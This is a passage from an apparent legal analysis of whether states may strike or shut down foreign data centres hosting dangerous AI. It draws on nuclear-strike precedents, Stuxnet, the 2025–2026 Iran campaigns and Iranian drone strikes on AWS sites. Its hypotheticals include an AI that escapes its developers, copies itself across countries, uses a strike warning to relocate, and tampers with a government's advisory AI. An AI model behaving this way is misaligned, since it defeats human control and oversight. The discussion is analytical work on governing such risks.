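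This silence does not meet the Commission's conditions, so it does not show that states had changed their minds since 1981. For months other governments did not know what Israel had hit, and Israel had made no legal claim for them to accept. The case does show that a brief attack on an isolated, undeclared site can do the attacker very little political harm when the victim would rather not discuss what was there. A government hiding an AI project might keep quiet for the same reason.

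### The Stuxnet sabotage

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. It had reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In 2012 the *New York Times* journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together.

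Neither government has officially acknowledged the Stuxnet operation, so neither has said whether it considered the sabotage self-defence, a countermeasure or no breach of international law. Iran blamed its enemies but did not ask the Security Council to treat the damage as an armed attack, and other governments said almost nothing about the law. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

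Stuxnet is the precedent that most resembles a remote operation against an AI system, although it destroyed machines and a remote shutdown doesn't have to. It is very weak evidence of customary law because no state has claimed a right to carry out such an operation. A state planning something similar could learn from it that covert sabotage may go unpunished, but couldn't cite it as legal authority.

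### The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the Israeli attack. American intelligence reports from early 2025 suggested that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days but would need at least a year to fit it into a missile warhead. They also concluded that Iran had not decided to build one.

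Israel's ambassador sent the Security Council a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. He called the operation a last resort and wrote that it was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He also referred to an "ongoing armed conflict" and to the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in April and October 2024. He did not mention Article 51 or use the term self-defence.

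In his letter, Sa'ar argued both that Israel and Iran were already at war and that Israel was acting in its last window to stop the threat. Some lawyers think that if the two countries were already at war, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent, although its strikes still had to be necessary and proportionate. If they were not at war, Israel needed the second argument. By making both, Sa'ar avoided relying on prevention alone, whereas Blum largely had relied on it in 1981.

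Five days after its strikes, the United States wrote to the UN Security Council claiming collective self-defence of Israel and saying it had aimed to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, 2025). It argued that, given Iran's record, it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear weapon unused, but it did not say that an Iranian attack was imminent. This argument relies on a judgment about a government's character rather than evidence of a planned attack. The US claim of collective self-defence also depends on Israel's own right of self-defence, because a state cannot collectively defend an ally that has no right to use force. Iran called the US claim "legally unfounded" in a letter published by the UN Security Council (2025).

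At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, representatives of Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful. Only Israel clearly supported them. Russia's foreign ministry called the strikes a gross violation of international law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Britain said that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat and that British forces had not taken part. Britain carefully avoided calling the strikes unlawful, as Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) points out, but it didn't call them lawful either. After Israel's first attacks, 21 Muslim states had issued a joint response, one of many calls for restraint that Outlook India's *Global Reactions To Israel's Strikes on Iran* (2025) describes.

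Michael Schmitt and the law professor Nicholas Tsagourias argued that existing law could justify Israel's attack, because a state may act in its last window of opportunity. *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) disputes this, counting at most four states that have claimed such a right: Britain, the United States, Australia and, judging by its letter, Israel. It contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers restated their narrow reading of Article 51 in 2019 and opposed the doctrine of pre-emptive attack.

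Four states cannot make a general custom over the objections of 120. But if the movement's statement means that an attack must already be in progress before a state may use force, the same 120 states also reject force against an imminent attack. Counting objections would then also weigh against the article's view that such force may be lawful.

A better criticism, made in Opinio Juris, is that the test is easy to loosen. In 2022, when Schmitt explained why Russia's invasion of Ukraine was unlawful, he said a state may strike first only if the other side is able to attack and has decided to do so, and the defender will have no later chance to defend itself. In 2025 he was willing to treat Iran's likely acquisition of a nuclear weapon in the near term as sufficient capability. The article finds no answer to how near or how likely that must be. The change matters for a rival's superintelligence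 project, as in Case 3, because the system does not exist yet. That rules out a strike under the 2022 version but might not under the 2025 version, though the acting state would still have to show that the rival had decided to attack.

### The campaign that began on 28 February 2026

The second campaign was much larger. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) reports close to 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader and much of its senior military command. In a statement of 21 April, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the US said its objectives were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy and to ensure that it never has nuclear weapons. Iran fired back at Israel, American forces and neighbouring states, where its targets included data centres.

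The American report to the Council, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2026), claimed both individual and collective self-defence. It called the campaign the "latest stage" of an ongoing conflict and listed Iranian attacks going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Israel also sent a letter invoking Article 51 that day, according to Meletis (2026). American officials gave other explanations in public. President Trump said that Iran had been going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but he later retreated from the idea. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

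The theory of a continuing war was weaker than it had been in 2025. The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen had accepted it then, but in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) they doubted it because ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front, and the nuclear threat was less imminent after the June strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme. Schmitt had been open to defending the 2025 attack, but shortly before the new campaign he and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification existed.

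Some lawyers defended the strikes. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) described them as lawful pre-emptive self-defence. Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, told DW that they were "completely lawful" in light of the purpose of the law and of Iran's nuclear ambitions. But limiting the unilateral use of force is also one of the Charter's purposes, and an appeal to purpose does not make up for the absence of an armed attack. Just Security made that objection to the April statement, arguing that the United States had not shown that Iran had committed an armed attack against either country.

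Other governments were more forgiving than most lawyers. The table groups the reactions reported in Shany and Cohen, Just Security's survey of the first day, and Shafaq News' *World powers split over US-Israel strikes, Iran retaliation*. It covers only some governments, so the length of a row does not measure how common a view was.

| Position on the US-Israeli campaign | Governments and organisations |
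|---|---|
| Support for the operation | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania |
| No verdict on legality, but support for the aims | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand |
| No part in the strikes and no condemnation of them | Britain |
| Breach of the rules acknowledged, but operation called justified | Belgium |
| Legality questioned or rejected | Spain, Italy, Norway, and France, which blamed Iran for the overall escalation |
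| Condemnation | China, Russia, Cuba, and the African Union, which also condemned Iran's retaliation |

Canada and Australia, in nearly identical words, supported US action to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, but neither named a legal right to take it. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, acknowledged that the operation did not comply with the norms, but considered it justified for global security. His acknowledgment that the operation broke the old rule is evidence that the rule still exists.

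The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* (2026), adopted on 11 March, condemns Iran's attacks on its neighbours but does not address the US-Israeli campaign. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises this omission because lawyers cannot judge a counterstrike without considering the force that came before it. The Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026) counts 136 co-sponsors for the resolution. Their co-sponsorship does not show that they supported the US-Israeli campaign. The resolution concerned missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, and the United States could have vetoed any criticism of itself.

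### Whether these reactions changed the law

The argument that states now tolerate strikes on catastrophic capabilities depends on a trend in their reactions. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn Israel, its ally, for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2007 almost no state objected when Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. By 2026 several governments that usually stress their respect for international law supported an attack far larger than the one on Osirak. An acting state could argue that states' conduct has superseded their older declarations, and that a project able to produce superintelligence is at least as dangerous as a centrifuge plant.

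The trend is real but mostly political. The attackers did not consistently claim a preventive right. Blum asked the Council to accept a broader right of self-defence for the nuclear age, and it refused. The American letters of 2025 and 2026 relied instead on past attacks, the defence of an ally and a war said to be in progress, which are versions of arguments that the Charter already recognises. Under the Nicaragua judgment, justifying a strike in those terms confirms the existing rule, even if the evidence is poor. Israel's last-window argument is closer to a new claim, but very few states have adopted it. The Bush administration argued more openly for a wider right in its 2002 doctrine, which did not win general acceptance either.

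Shany and Cohen offer two explanations for why governments tolerated a campaign that most lawyers thought unlawful. Some governments may have regarded it as "illegal but legitimate" because Iran had massacred protesters and threatened its neighbours. That description was first used for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The campaign may instead mark the return of a right of self-preservation, which nineteenth-century states invoked to justify almost anything they thought essential to their survival. Shany and Cohen think both ideas are open to abuse, but warn that more states will act outside the law if the Security Council keeps failing to deal with existential threats.

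*Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that neither attacker proposed a rule it would let others use. They did not ask the Security Council or the General Assembly for approval, and they set out no doctrine that a rival could invoke against them. This seems right as a matter of law. If states had a general right to destroy dangerous capabilities, Iran, for instance, could invoke it against Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal. The governments that supported the campaign gave no sign that they would accept that.

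Many governments avoided the legal question partly because calling the strikes unlawful would have offended the United States, while calling them lawful would have created a precedent that states they fear could use. Their silence leaves the rule unchanged for now, but if states keep responding this way for decades when others openly justify strikes as preventive, the argument that they have accepted this justification will get stronger. *War over law* (2026), from the European think tank ECFR, also warns that some leaders' comments could further weaken the principle of non-aggression.

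Based on the record so far, a state that successfully struck an AI project could expect some allies to forgive it, especially if the target were an unpopular government, but it could not show that international law permitted the strike.

### Why the nuclear cases are a poor guide for AI

Even if state practice had created a right to strike nuclear programmes, extending it to AI would need a separate justification. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty limits superintelligence, so the rival in Case 3 would not be breaking a promise. Breaching the NPT does not by itself permit an attack, but it gives other governments a reason to side with the attacker, and they would not have that reason in Case 3. The host could also quote Resolution 487, which recognised the right of all states to programmes of "technological and nuclear development"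 for peaceful purposes.

AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, whose independent findings helped Iraq in the 1981 dispute and hurt Iran in the 2025 one. In an AI crisis, the Security Council would probably have only the acting state's intelligence and the host state's denial. Bombing can also leave outsiders knowing less. The 2025 strikes cut off the IAEA's access, and it could no longer account for about 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). With AI, there may be no reliable inventory outside the developer even before a strike.

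Osirak and the Iranian enrichment plants belonged to governments and had few uses outside their nuclear programmes. Most advanced AI runs in commercial data centres that also serve businesses and public bodies, often in several countries. A strike on a large data centre would therefore cause losses for governments that had nothing at stake at al-Kibar, and the attacker could not count on them to stay silent again.

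A nuclear programme also passes through stages that experts can recognise. Uranium for a bomb is usually enriched to about 90%, and the state must then build a device and a way to deliver it. Even with these markers, governments disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent of a finished weapon, and the amount of computing used in training can be measured but is a poor guide to what a model will do.

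Even without a treaty or inspectors, a state could propose talks, inspections or a joint pause before striking. This is a reply to supporters of early strikes, who might argue that these gaps make force more necessary because they leave no peaceful procedure to try first. If the state had never made such a proposal, its strike would fail even the lenient test that Kirkpatrick applied to Israel in 1981.

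The precedents are even less useful in Case 2, because all of these attacks targeted governments suspected of wanting a weapon, not a machine that had escaped its developers' control.

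## Necessity and proportionality of striking a data centre

Suppose the acting state has a right of self-defence because an AI system in the host state is committing an armed attack or is about to. Any strike on the data centre must still be necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to that aim. The law of war also limits what the state may target, even in lawful self-defence.

### The steps that come before a missile

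Defensive necessity makes force a last resort. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) explains that force must be the state's only reasonable choice. This test is more lenient than the plea of necessity, which usually fails if the state had any other option, however expensive. According to *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026), the state need not have tried peaceful measures first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Roscini adds that lawyers strongly presume such measures inadequate while an attack is under way. That presumption makes sense for an invasion but is weaker in Case 1, where an engineer in the host state might end the attack by unplugging a cable.

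The easiest step is to contact the developer. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have switched off its agents, but it did not identify them as its own until days later. A developer cannot help if it has lost control of its system, and will not help if it is the attacker. In Case 3 the developer is the rival government, so contacting it means negotiating. Roscini notes that a state should generally demand an end to the attack before it uses force, unless the demand would clearly be futile.

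The acting state should also ask the host to cut the building's power or network connection. O'Meara finds that force is unnecessary where the host acts effectively against a private attacker. Case 1 assumes that the host cannot stop the system within hours. A government can order a utility to disconnect a building, but large data centres have batteries and generators, and often several network cables, so officials may have to send people to the site. The acting state should therefore request a specific action and find out how long it would take. If the host needs six hours and the power grid can keep working for eight, a missile strike is unnecessary.

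The acting state can block the attacking traffic on its own networks. In O'Meara's view, force is unnecessary, whether by missile or by a cyber operation that amounts to force, if firewalls, software repairs or other defences can reliably and completely defeat the attack. Under this test, a state need not rely on a firewall that stops nine intrusions in ten if the tenth cuts off a city's electricity. An AI system might also find new weaknesses faster than engineers can repair them.

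If a remote shutdown can stop the system without amounting to force, a missile strike fails the test of necessity. Even if the shutdown does amount to force, a state should normally try it before a missile, because a state may not use more destructive weapons when less destructive ones would work. O'Meara accepts that states without the skills or access for a remote operation may need conventional force, and that a state may answer a cyberattack with a missile if the response is otherwise necessary and proportionate.

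The acting state could plausibly reach the point of a missile strike only in Case 1. In Cases 2 and 3 it has not yet been attacked, so it usually has time for at least one of the earlier steps.

### Whether a strike would work if copies exist

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and needs to run, stored as ordinary computer files. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Running such a model takes expensive chips, but copying it does not. A missile would destroy the chips and any copies of the weights in one building, but not copies kept elsewhere.

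O'Meara writes that a state using defensive force must choose targets that serve a defensive purpose, and should in principle aim at the source of the attack. If other copies of the AI system can continue the attack without interruption, destroying one data centre does not defend anyone. The strike then fails the test of necessity even if it kills nobody, and it looks more like a reprisal, which the law forbids.

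However, a strike doesn't have to end the attack by itself. O'Meara notes that a state may combine force with other measures. In Case 1, destroying the only running copy might give engineers time to repair the grid's defences before anyone could start another. That could satisfy necessity even if the weights survived elsewhere. The acting state would need evidence about whether another copy existed and, if so, how quickly it could resume the attack.

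The wars of 2026 suggest that bombing is better at destroying hardware than at stopping software. A Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv on 23 September. Only about one in 20 of its operator's customers suffered, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. One of them, in Sasovo, housed two supercomputers and stopped operating completely (Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026)). Yandex had used the supercomputers to train its language model. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reported a researcher's view that repairs could be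 difficult because sanctions and high global demand limit supplies of equipment.

In Case 3, destroying the rival's largest cluster of chips might delay its project by months, even if its developers had saved their progress elsewhere. But they could rebuild, and the acting state might feel it had to strike again. Roscini stresses that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a defensive operation, so a justification for the first strike would not cover a campaign lasting years.

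The escaped system in Case 2 is harder to stop if it has spread. Suppose there are ten copies in ten countries, the acting state knows where all of them are, and each strike has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one survives and copies itself again, the state will have bombed up to ten buildings and only delayed the system. A strike could also destroy the logs that show where the system went, making other copies harder to find.

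A government might instead release a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, to delete every copy of the AI it finds. O'Meara thinks using a worm in self-defence would probably fail the test of necessity, since it could enter computers that had nothing to do with the attack. It may also fail the test of proportionality if nobody can estimate how much civilian harm it would do.

### Measuring force against the harm or the aim

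Roscini sets out two ways to measure proportionality in self-defence. The quantitative approach compares the scale and effects of the response with those of the attack, while the purpose-based approach compares the response with what is needed to end the attack. Like most scholars, he prefers the purpose-based approach, because the quantitative one could deny a state its only effective defence.

The International Court of Justice has used language that supports both comparing a response with the attack that prompted it and judging the response by its purpose. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, it found that an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was disproportionate to the mining of one warship, in which nobody died. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court could not say definitively whether their use would be unlawful when a state's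 survival was at stake. Roscini reads the opinion as support for the purpose-based approach.

The quantitative approach could allow too much force in an AI emergency, because a strike that kills 500 people seems small if a government fears a catastrophe that would kill a million. Under the purpose-based approach, the feared catastrophe would not justify those 500 deaths if cutting two cables would stop the system. The purpose-based approach is the better test for AI emergencies, since outsiders have some chance of checking what it would take to stop a system.

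O'Meara adds that the operation as a whole must not do excessive harm to civilians, other states or the international community. Even if a missile were the only way to end a power cut, it could be disproportionate if it killed the night shift and disabled a hospital network. Where no attack has begun, Roscini requires a reasonable expectation of the attack's form and effects. In Case 2 the acting state cannot describe the attack it fears, so it cannot easily say how much force would be enough.

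The place and duration of the response also matter. In the 2005 case about Uganda's operations in the Congo, Uganda could not justify seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from its border as a response to cross-border raids. By the same reasoning, an attack from one data centre would not normally justify bombing the developer's other sites or a chip factory. If a private group is behind the attack, the acting state may target the host state's infrastructure only if the group is using it. The acting state must stop once the attack is over, although a series of attacks can justify one larger response. O'Meara advises states that do not yet know the scale of a cyberattack to begin with a limited response.

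Governments may ask AI to help judge whether a strike is necessary and proportionate. Roscini thinks it could estimate whether milder measures would work and how many people a strike might kill. But he doubts that programmers can turn ideas like "reasonable" and "excessive" into code, and he urges caution. In an AI emergency, a government would also have to be sure that the dangerous system had not tampered with the one advising it.

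### When a data centre becomes a military objective

The law of war applies from the first missile, because hostilities between two states create an international armed conflict. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. Attackers may target only military objectives, and a building is either a military objective or a civilian object. To be a military objective, it must meet two conditions:

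- its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action;
- destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For data centres, "use" means what the armed forces are doing there now, and "purpose" means what they will do there later. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would normally qualify as a military objective, but one that stores park rangers' personnel records would not. A contract between the owner and the armed forces is not enough, and neither is the fact that someone trained a military model there before the war, because the building itself must serve the forces now or be almost certain to do so later. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

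Lawyers assess each site separately. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* summarises Michael Schmitt's view that finding one facility to be a military objective does not make the next one a military objective. He also does not count economic or psychological gains as military advantage. A state therefore could not declare an AI company a military objective and bomb everything it owned.

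### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks in the Gulf tested these rules in March 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged.

Accounts differ on whether the Bahrain data centre was hit directly. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts it as struck. Just Security cites reports that a drone hit nearby and damaged the site indirectly, though it was unclear whether the drone had missed or been aimed at something else. iPress' *Коли хмара стає мішенню. Майбутнє війни*, a Ukrainian translation of an American article, also attributes the damage to a strike on a neighbouring site. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone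 Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) reports that AWS said drones had damaged all three data centres, which fits either account. The more detailed reports favour indirect damage in Bahrain, so the two sites in the UAE are the only clear direct hits.

AWS divides each region into separate zones so customers can keep working if one fails. The attacks seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the usual backup arrangements failed (Abuwasel 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Several banks and payment companies reported outages, as did the ride-hailing company Careem. In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, although most customers had resumed work in other regions, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

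Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, and state television said the aim was to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Abuwasel reports that state media also called the sites legitimate targets because the US military was using AI hosted on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

The statement about identifying the centres' role would not justify an attack, because an attacker must verify a target before hitting it. The claim about military AI is more serious, because American forces do use Amazon's cloud services and were reportedly using Claude during the campaign. But Just Security found no public evidence that they were using these buildings, and American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on its bases unless an official authorises otherwise. It is more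 plausible that forces in the region ran AI in these data centres, because nearby computers respond faster.

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the attacks likely war crimes. Just Security concluded that they were unlawful if the armed forces were neither using the data centres nor almost certain to do so, but that too little was known for a definitive judgment. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) found that the public record did not establish that the attacks were lawful. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. That is a reasonable proposal, but existing law contains no such exemption.

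Buzatu points out that cloud companies move work between sites and hide the details from outsiders for security reasons. An attacker may therefore have good evidence that an army uses a company's cloud but no evidence that it uses a particular building. In an AI emergency, the system might also move after officials choose a target but before the missile arrives.

### Civilian customers in the same building

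If armed forces use part of a data centre in a way that meets both conditions, the whole building can become a military objective. Even then, an attack must not cause civilian harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Proportionality in self-defence is a separate limit, which the strike must also satisfy.

| Question | Proportionality in self-defence | Proportionality in the law of war |
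|---|---|---|
| What is the harm compared with? | What is needed to end the armed attack | The military advantage expected from the strike |
| What do lawyers assess? | The defensive operation as a whole | Each attack |
| Whose losses count? | Those of soldiers and civilians, as well as harm to other states and the environment | Those of civilians, including civilian property |

Governments disagree about whether damage to civilian servers inside a military objective counts when assessing proportionality. The United States and Israel do not count it when it is impossible to hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross does. On either view, attackers must consider deaths, injuries and damage outside the targeted building, including foreseeable indirect effects. The failure of a hospital's systems could count if patients would suffer physical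 harm. Being unable to order food or check a bank balance would not count unless it led to something like serious hunger. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object", so the permanent loss of customers' files in the Gulf might not count.

Backup copies matter differently under the law of armed conflict and the law of self-defence. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that backups elsewhere should not affect whether destroying a data centre offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that one site can remain a military objective, but points out that the advantage of hitting it may be small, which reduces the civilian harm an attacker may accept. In self-defence, backups can make the strike unnecessary, in which case the question of acceptable civilian harm does not arise.

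Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They have to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. On the Red Cross's approach, reducing harm could mean disabling particular servers remotely or hitting one hall instead of the whole building. A warning might give staff time to leave, but an AI system that learned of it could use that time to copy itself elsewhere. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The acting state would therefore do better to disconnect the building before giving a warning, if it can, and doing so might make the strike unnecessary.

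The defending side must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, but its failure to do so does not release the attacker from its own duties. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) applies the defender's duty to digital infrastructure. Just Security suggests that armed forces avoid data centres that also serve civilians, keep their own systems physically separate, or at least not share a site with critical health or banking data. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained modules for the US military. Klonowska and Schmitt, who also wrote Just Security's March analysis, point out in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war.

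### An AI system that serves no army

These rules fit badly with an AI system that is dangerous but not military. In Case 2 no armed forces are using the escaped system, so the data centre housing it does not contribute to military action. Destroying it might make the acting state safer, but would not give that state a military advantage over an enemy. According to UA.News, Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, said that hosting propaganda accounts or bot networks does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target. An escaped AI system could be far more dangerous than a propaganda bot, but his point that harmful use is not necessarily military use still applies.

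In Case 1, whether the data centre is a military objective depends on who is using the system. If the host's armed forces are directing it against the grid, the data centre probably qualifies. If nobody is directing it, the acting state would have to argue that the system's own attack is "military action". That argument has some basis, because the definition does not expressly specify whose action counts. But the law of war regulates fighting between states and organised armed groups, and software that acts for nobody is not a state or an armed group.

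If that argument fails, a strike could satisfy the law of self-defence and still be a war crime. Roscini explains that self-defence may exceptionally permit force against a civilian object if essential to stop an armed attack, but that the law of war still forbids it. A remote shutdown might avoid the problem. The Tallinn Manual defines a cyber attack in war as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A shutdown that the company could reverse by restarting its computers would probably fall outside that definition, although France also counts a temporary loss of service as an attack.

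In Case 3, the armed forces may already use the rival's data centre for planning or intelligence, which could make it a military objective in a war. If only civilian researchers work there, the acting state would have to show that military use was almost certain. A general suspicion that any government would give superintelligence to its generals is not enough. Even clear proof would show only that the building was a lawful target once a war had begun, not that the acting state had a right to start one.

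## How the action would be judged afterwards

A government that bombed or shut down a foreign data centre would have to justify the action to other governments within days, and perhaps to a court years later. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1992 over attacks on its oil platforms, and the court ruled in 2003.

### The report under Article 51

Article 51 does not define how soon an "immediate" report must reach the Security Council, or require the report to contain evidence. The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and reported it in a letter dated 10 March, according to the Security Council's record. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) quotes the American claim that the attacks were "necessary and proportionate". Waltz (2026), the American ambassador who signed the letter, also wrote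 that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith, a claim other governments could not check without records of the talks.

A late or missing report does not by itself make a strike unlawful. In the Nicaragua case, the Court said the absence of a report may indicate that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

The report also commits the acting state to a legal argument. If the state reports a remote shutdown as self-defence, it implies that an armed attack was under way or imminent, and it may struggle to plead necessity instead, which carries no duty to report to the Council. In Case 1, the acting state might do best to send a short letter within hours, identifying the system and describing what the state did to stop it, and to send the technical evidence later.

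### The Security Council and the General Assembly

Any UN member can bring the matter to the Security Council. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as whether to hold a meeting, so a permanent member might be unable to block a debate about its own strike. It could still veto a resolution condemning the strike. Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's strike on Osirak, passed only because the United States, Israel's ally, chose not to veto it.

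Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a Security Council veto to debate the matter. It has also deplored invasions by permanent members, including the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, by 108 votes to 9, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, by 141 to 5. Neither vote ended the operation, but such votes are evidence of what governments think the law is.

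The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did over Israel's barrier. The acting state does not have to consent, so this may be the most likely way for judges to consider a strike by the United States or China. The opinion would not be binding, and the judges might have little more than public reports to work from if the acting state kept its intelligence secret.

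### Getting the case before the Court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so through a general declaration, a treaty clause or an agreement to submit a particular case. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a general declaration in force, and its declaration has exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration while the Nicaragua case was under way.

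Iran had to base its case about the oil platforms on a 1955 friendship treaty, which limited what it could win. The Court found that the American attacks were not justified as self-defence, but it awarded Iran nothing because the attacks had not interfered with the bilateral trade that the treaty protected. In 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving that treaty as well. A host state would need another treaty with the acting state that covered a destroyed data centre.

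A favourable judgment may be impossible to enforce. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, but the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

### Who must prove what

The Oil Platforms judgment places the burden of proof on the state that claims self-defence. The United States had to prove that an armed attack had taken place and that Iran was responsible for it. To show that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship, the United States pointed to other mines in the area whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

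Evidence about AI could easily fall short in the same way. The acting state might prove that the attacking system was a copy of a model developed in the host state, but someone could have stolen or downloaded that model. The match would identify the developer without showing who was using the system.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the Court for rejecting the American evidence without explaining what standard it had applied. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It has not decided whether every claim of an armed attack is grave enough to require this. A government planning a strike should assume that its evidence must do more than make an attack seem likely.

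A state claiming self-defence bears the burden of proof, and may fail to meet it if it keeps its best evidence secret. This could happen even if the Court does not hold the secrecy itself against the state, as it did not when Britain withheld naval orders on security grounds in the Corfu Channel case.

### Facts as they appeared or as they were

The Court also held in the Oil Platforms case that necessity is "strict and objective", leaving no room for a "measure of discretion". The United States therefore could not win just by showing that it sincerely thought its attacks were necessary. But judges applying an objective test could still ask either what was actually true or what a reasonable government would have believed on the evidence it had.

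The Tallinn experts preferred to judge a decision to act in self-defence on the information available when the state made it, not on what came to light afterwards. This matters if a state bombs a data centre on strong evidence that later turns out to be wrong.

*The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) sets out three possible rules for such mistakes. The law could excuse any honest mistake, only an honest mistake that was also reasonable, or none at all. The article is about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq. All 176 people on board were killed.

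### The argument for excusing a reasonable mistake

The law allows a state to defend itself in an emergency, when it may have only minutes to decide. Supporters of an excuse for mistaken self-defence think it would be unfair to call a state a wrongdoer because of facts that nobody in its position could have known. A government that feared being judged this way might also wait too long when an attack was real.

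One relevant case dates from July 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake about whether an attack was happening, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other states seemed to agree. The United States later paid the victims' families but did not admit liability.

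The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively supported an excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes, but only for on-the-spot reactions in circumstances that meet Webster's *Caroline* formula. The excuse might cover a mistaken remote shutdown in Case 1 while the power grid was failing. It would not cover Case 3, where the acting state has months to check its information.

### The argument that self-defence has no such excuse

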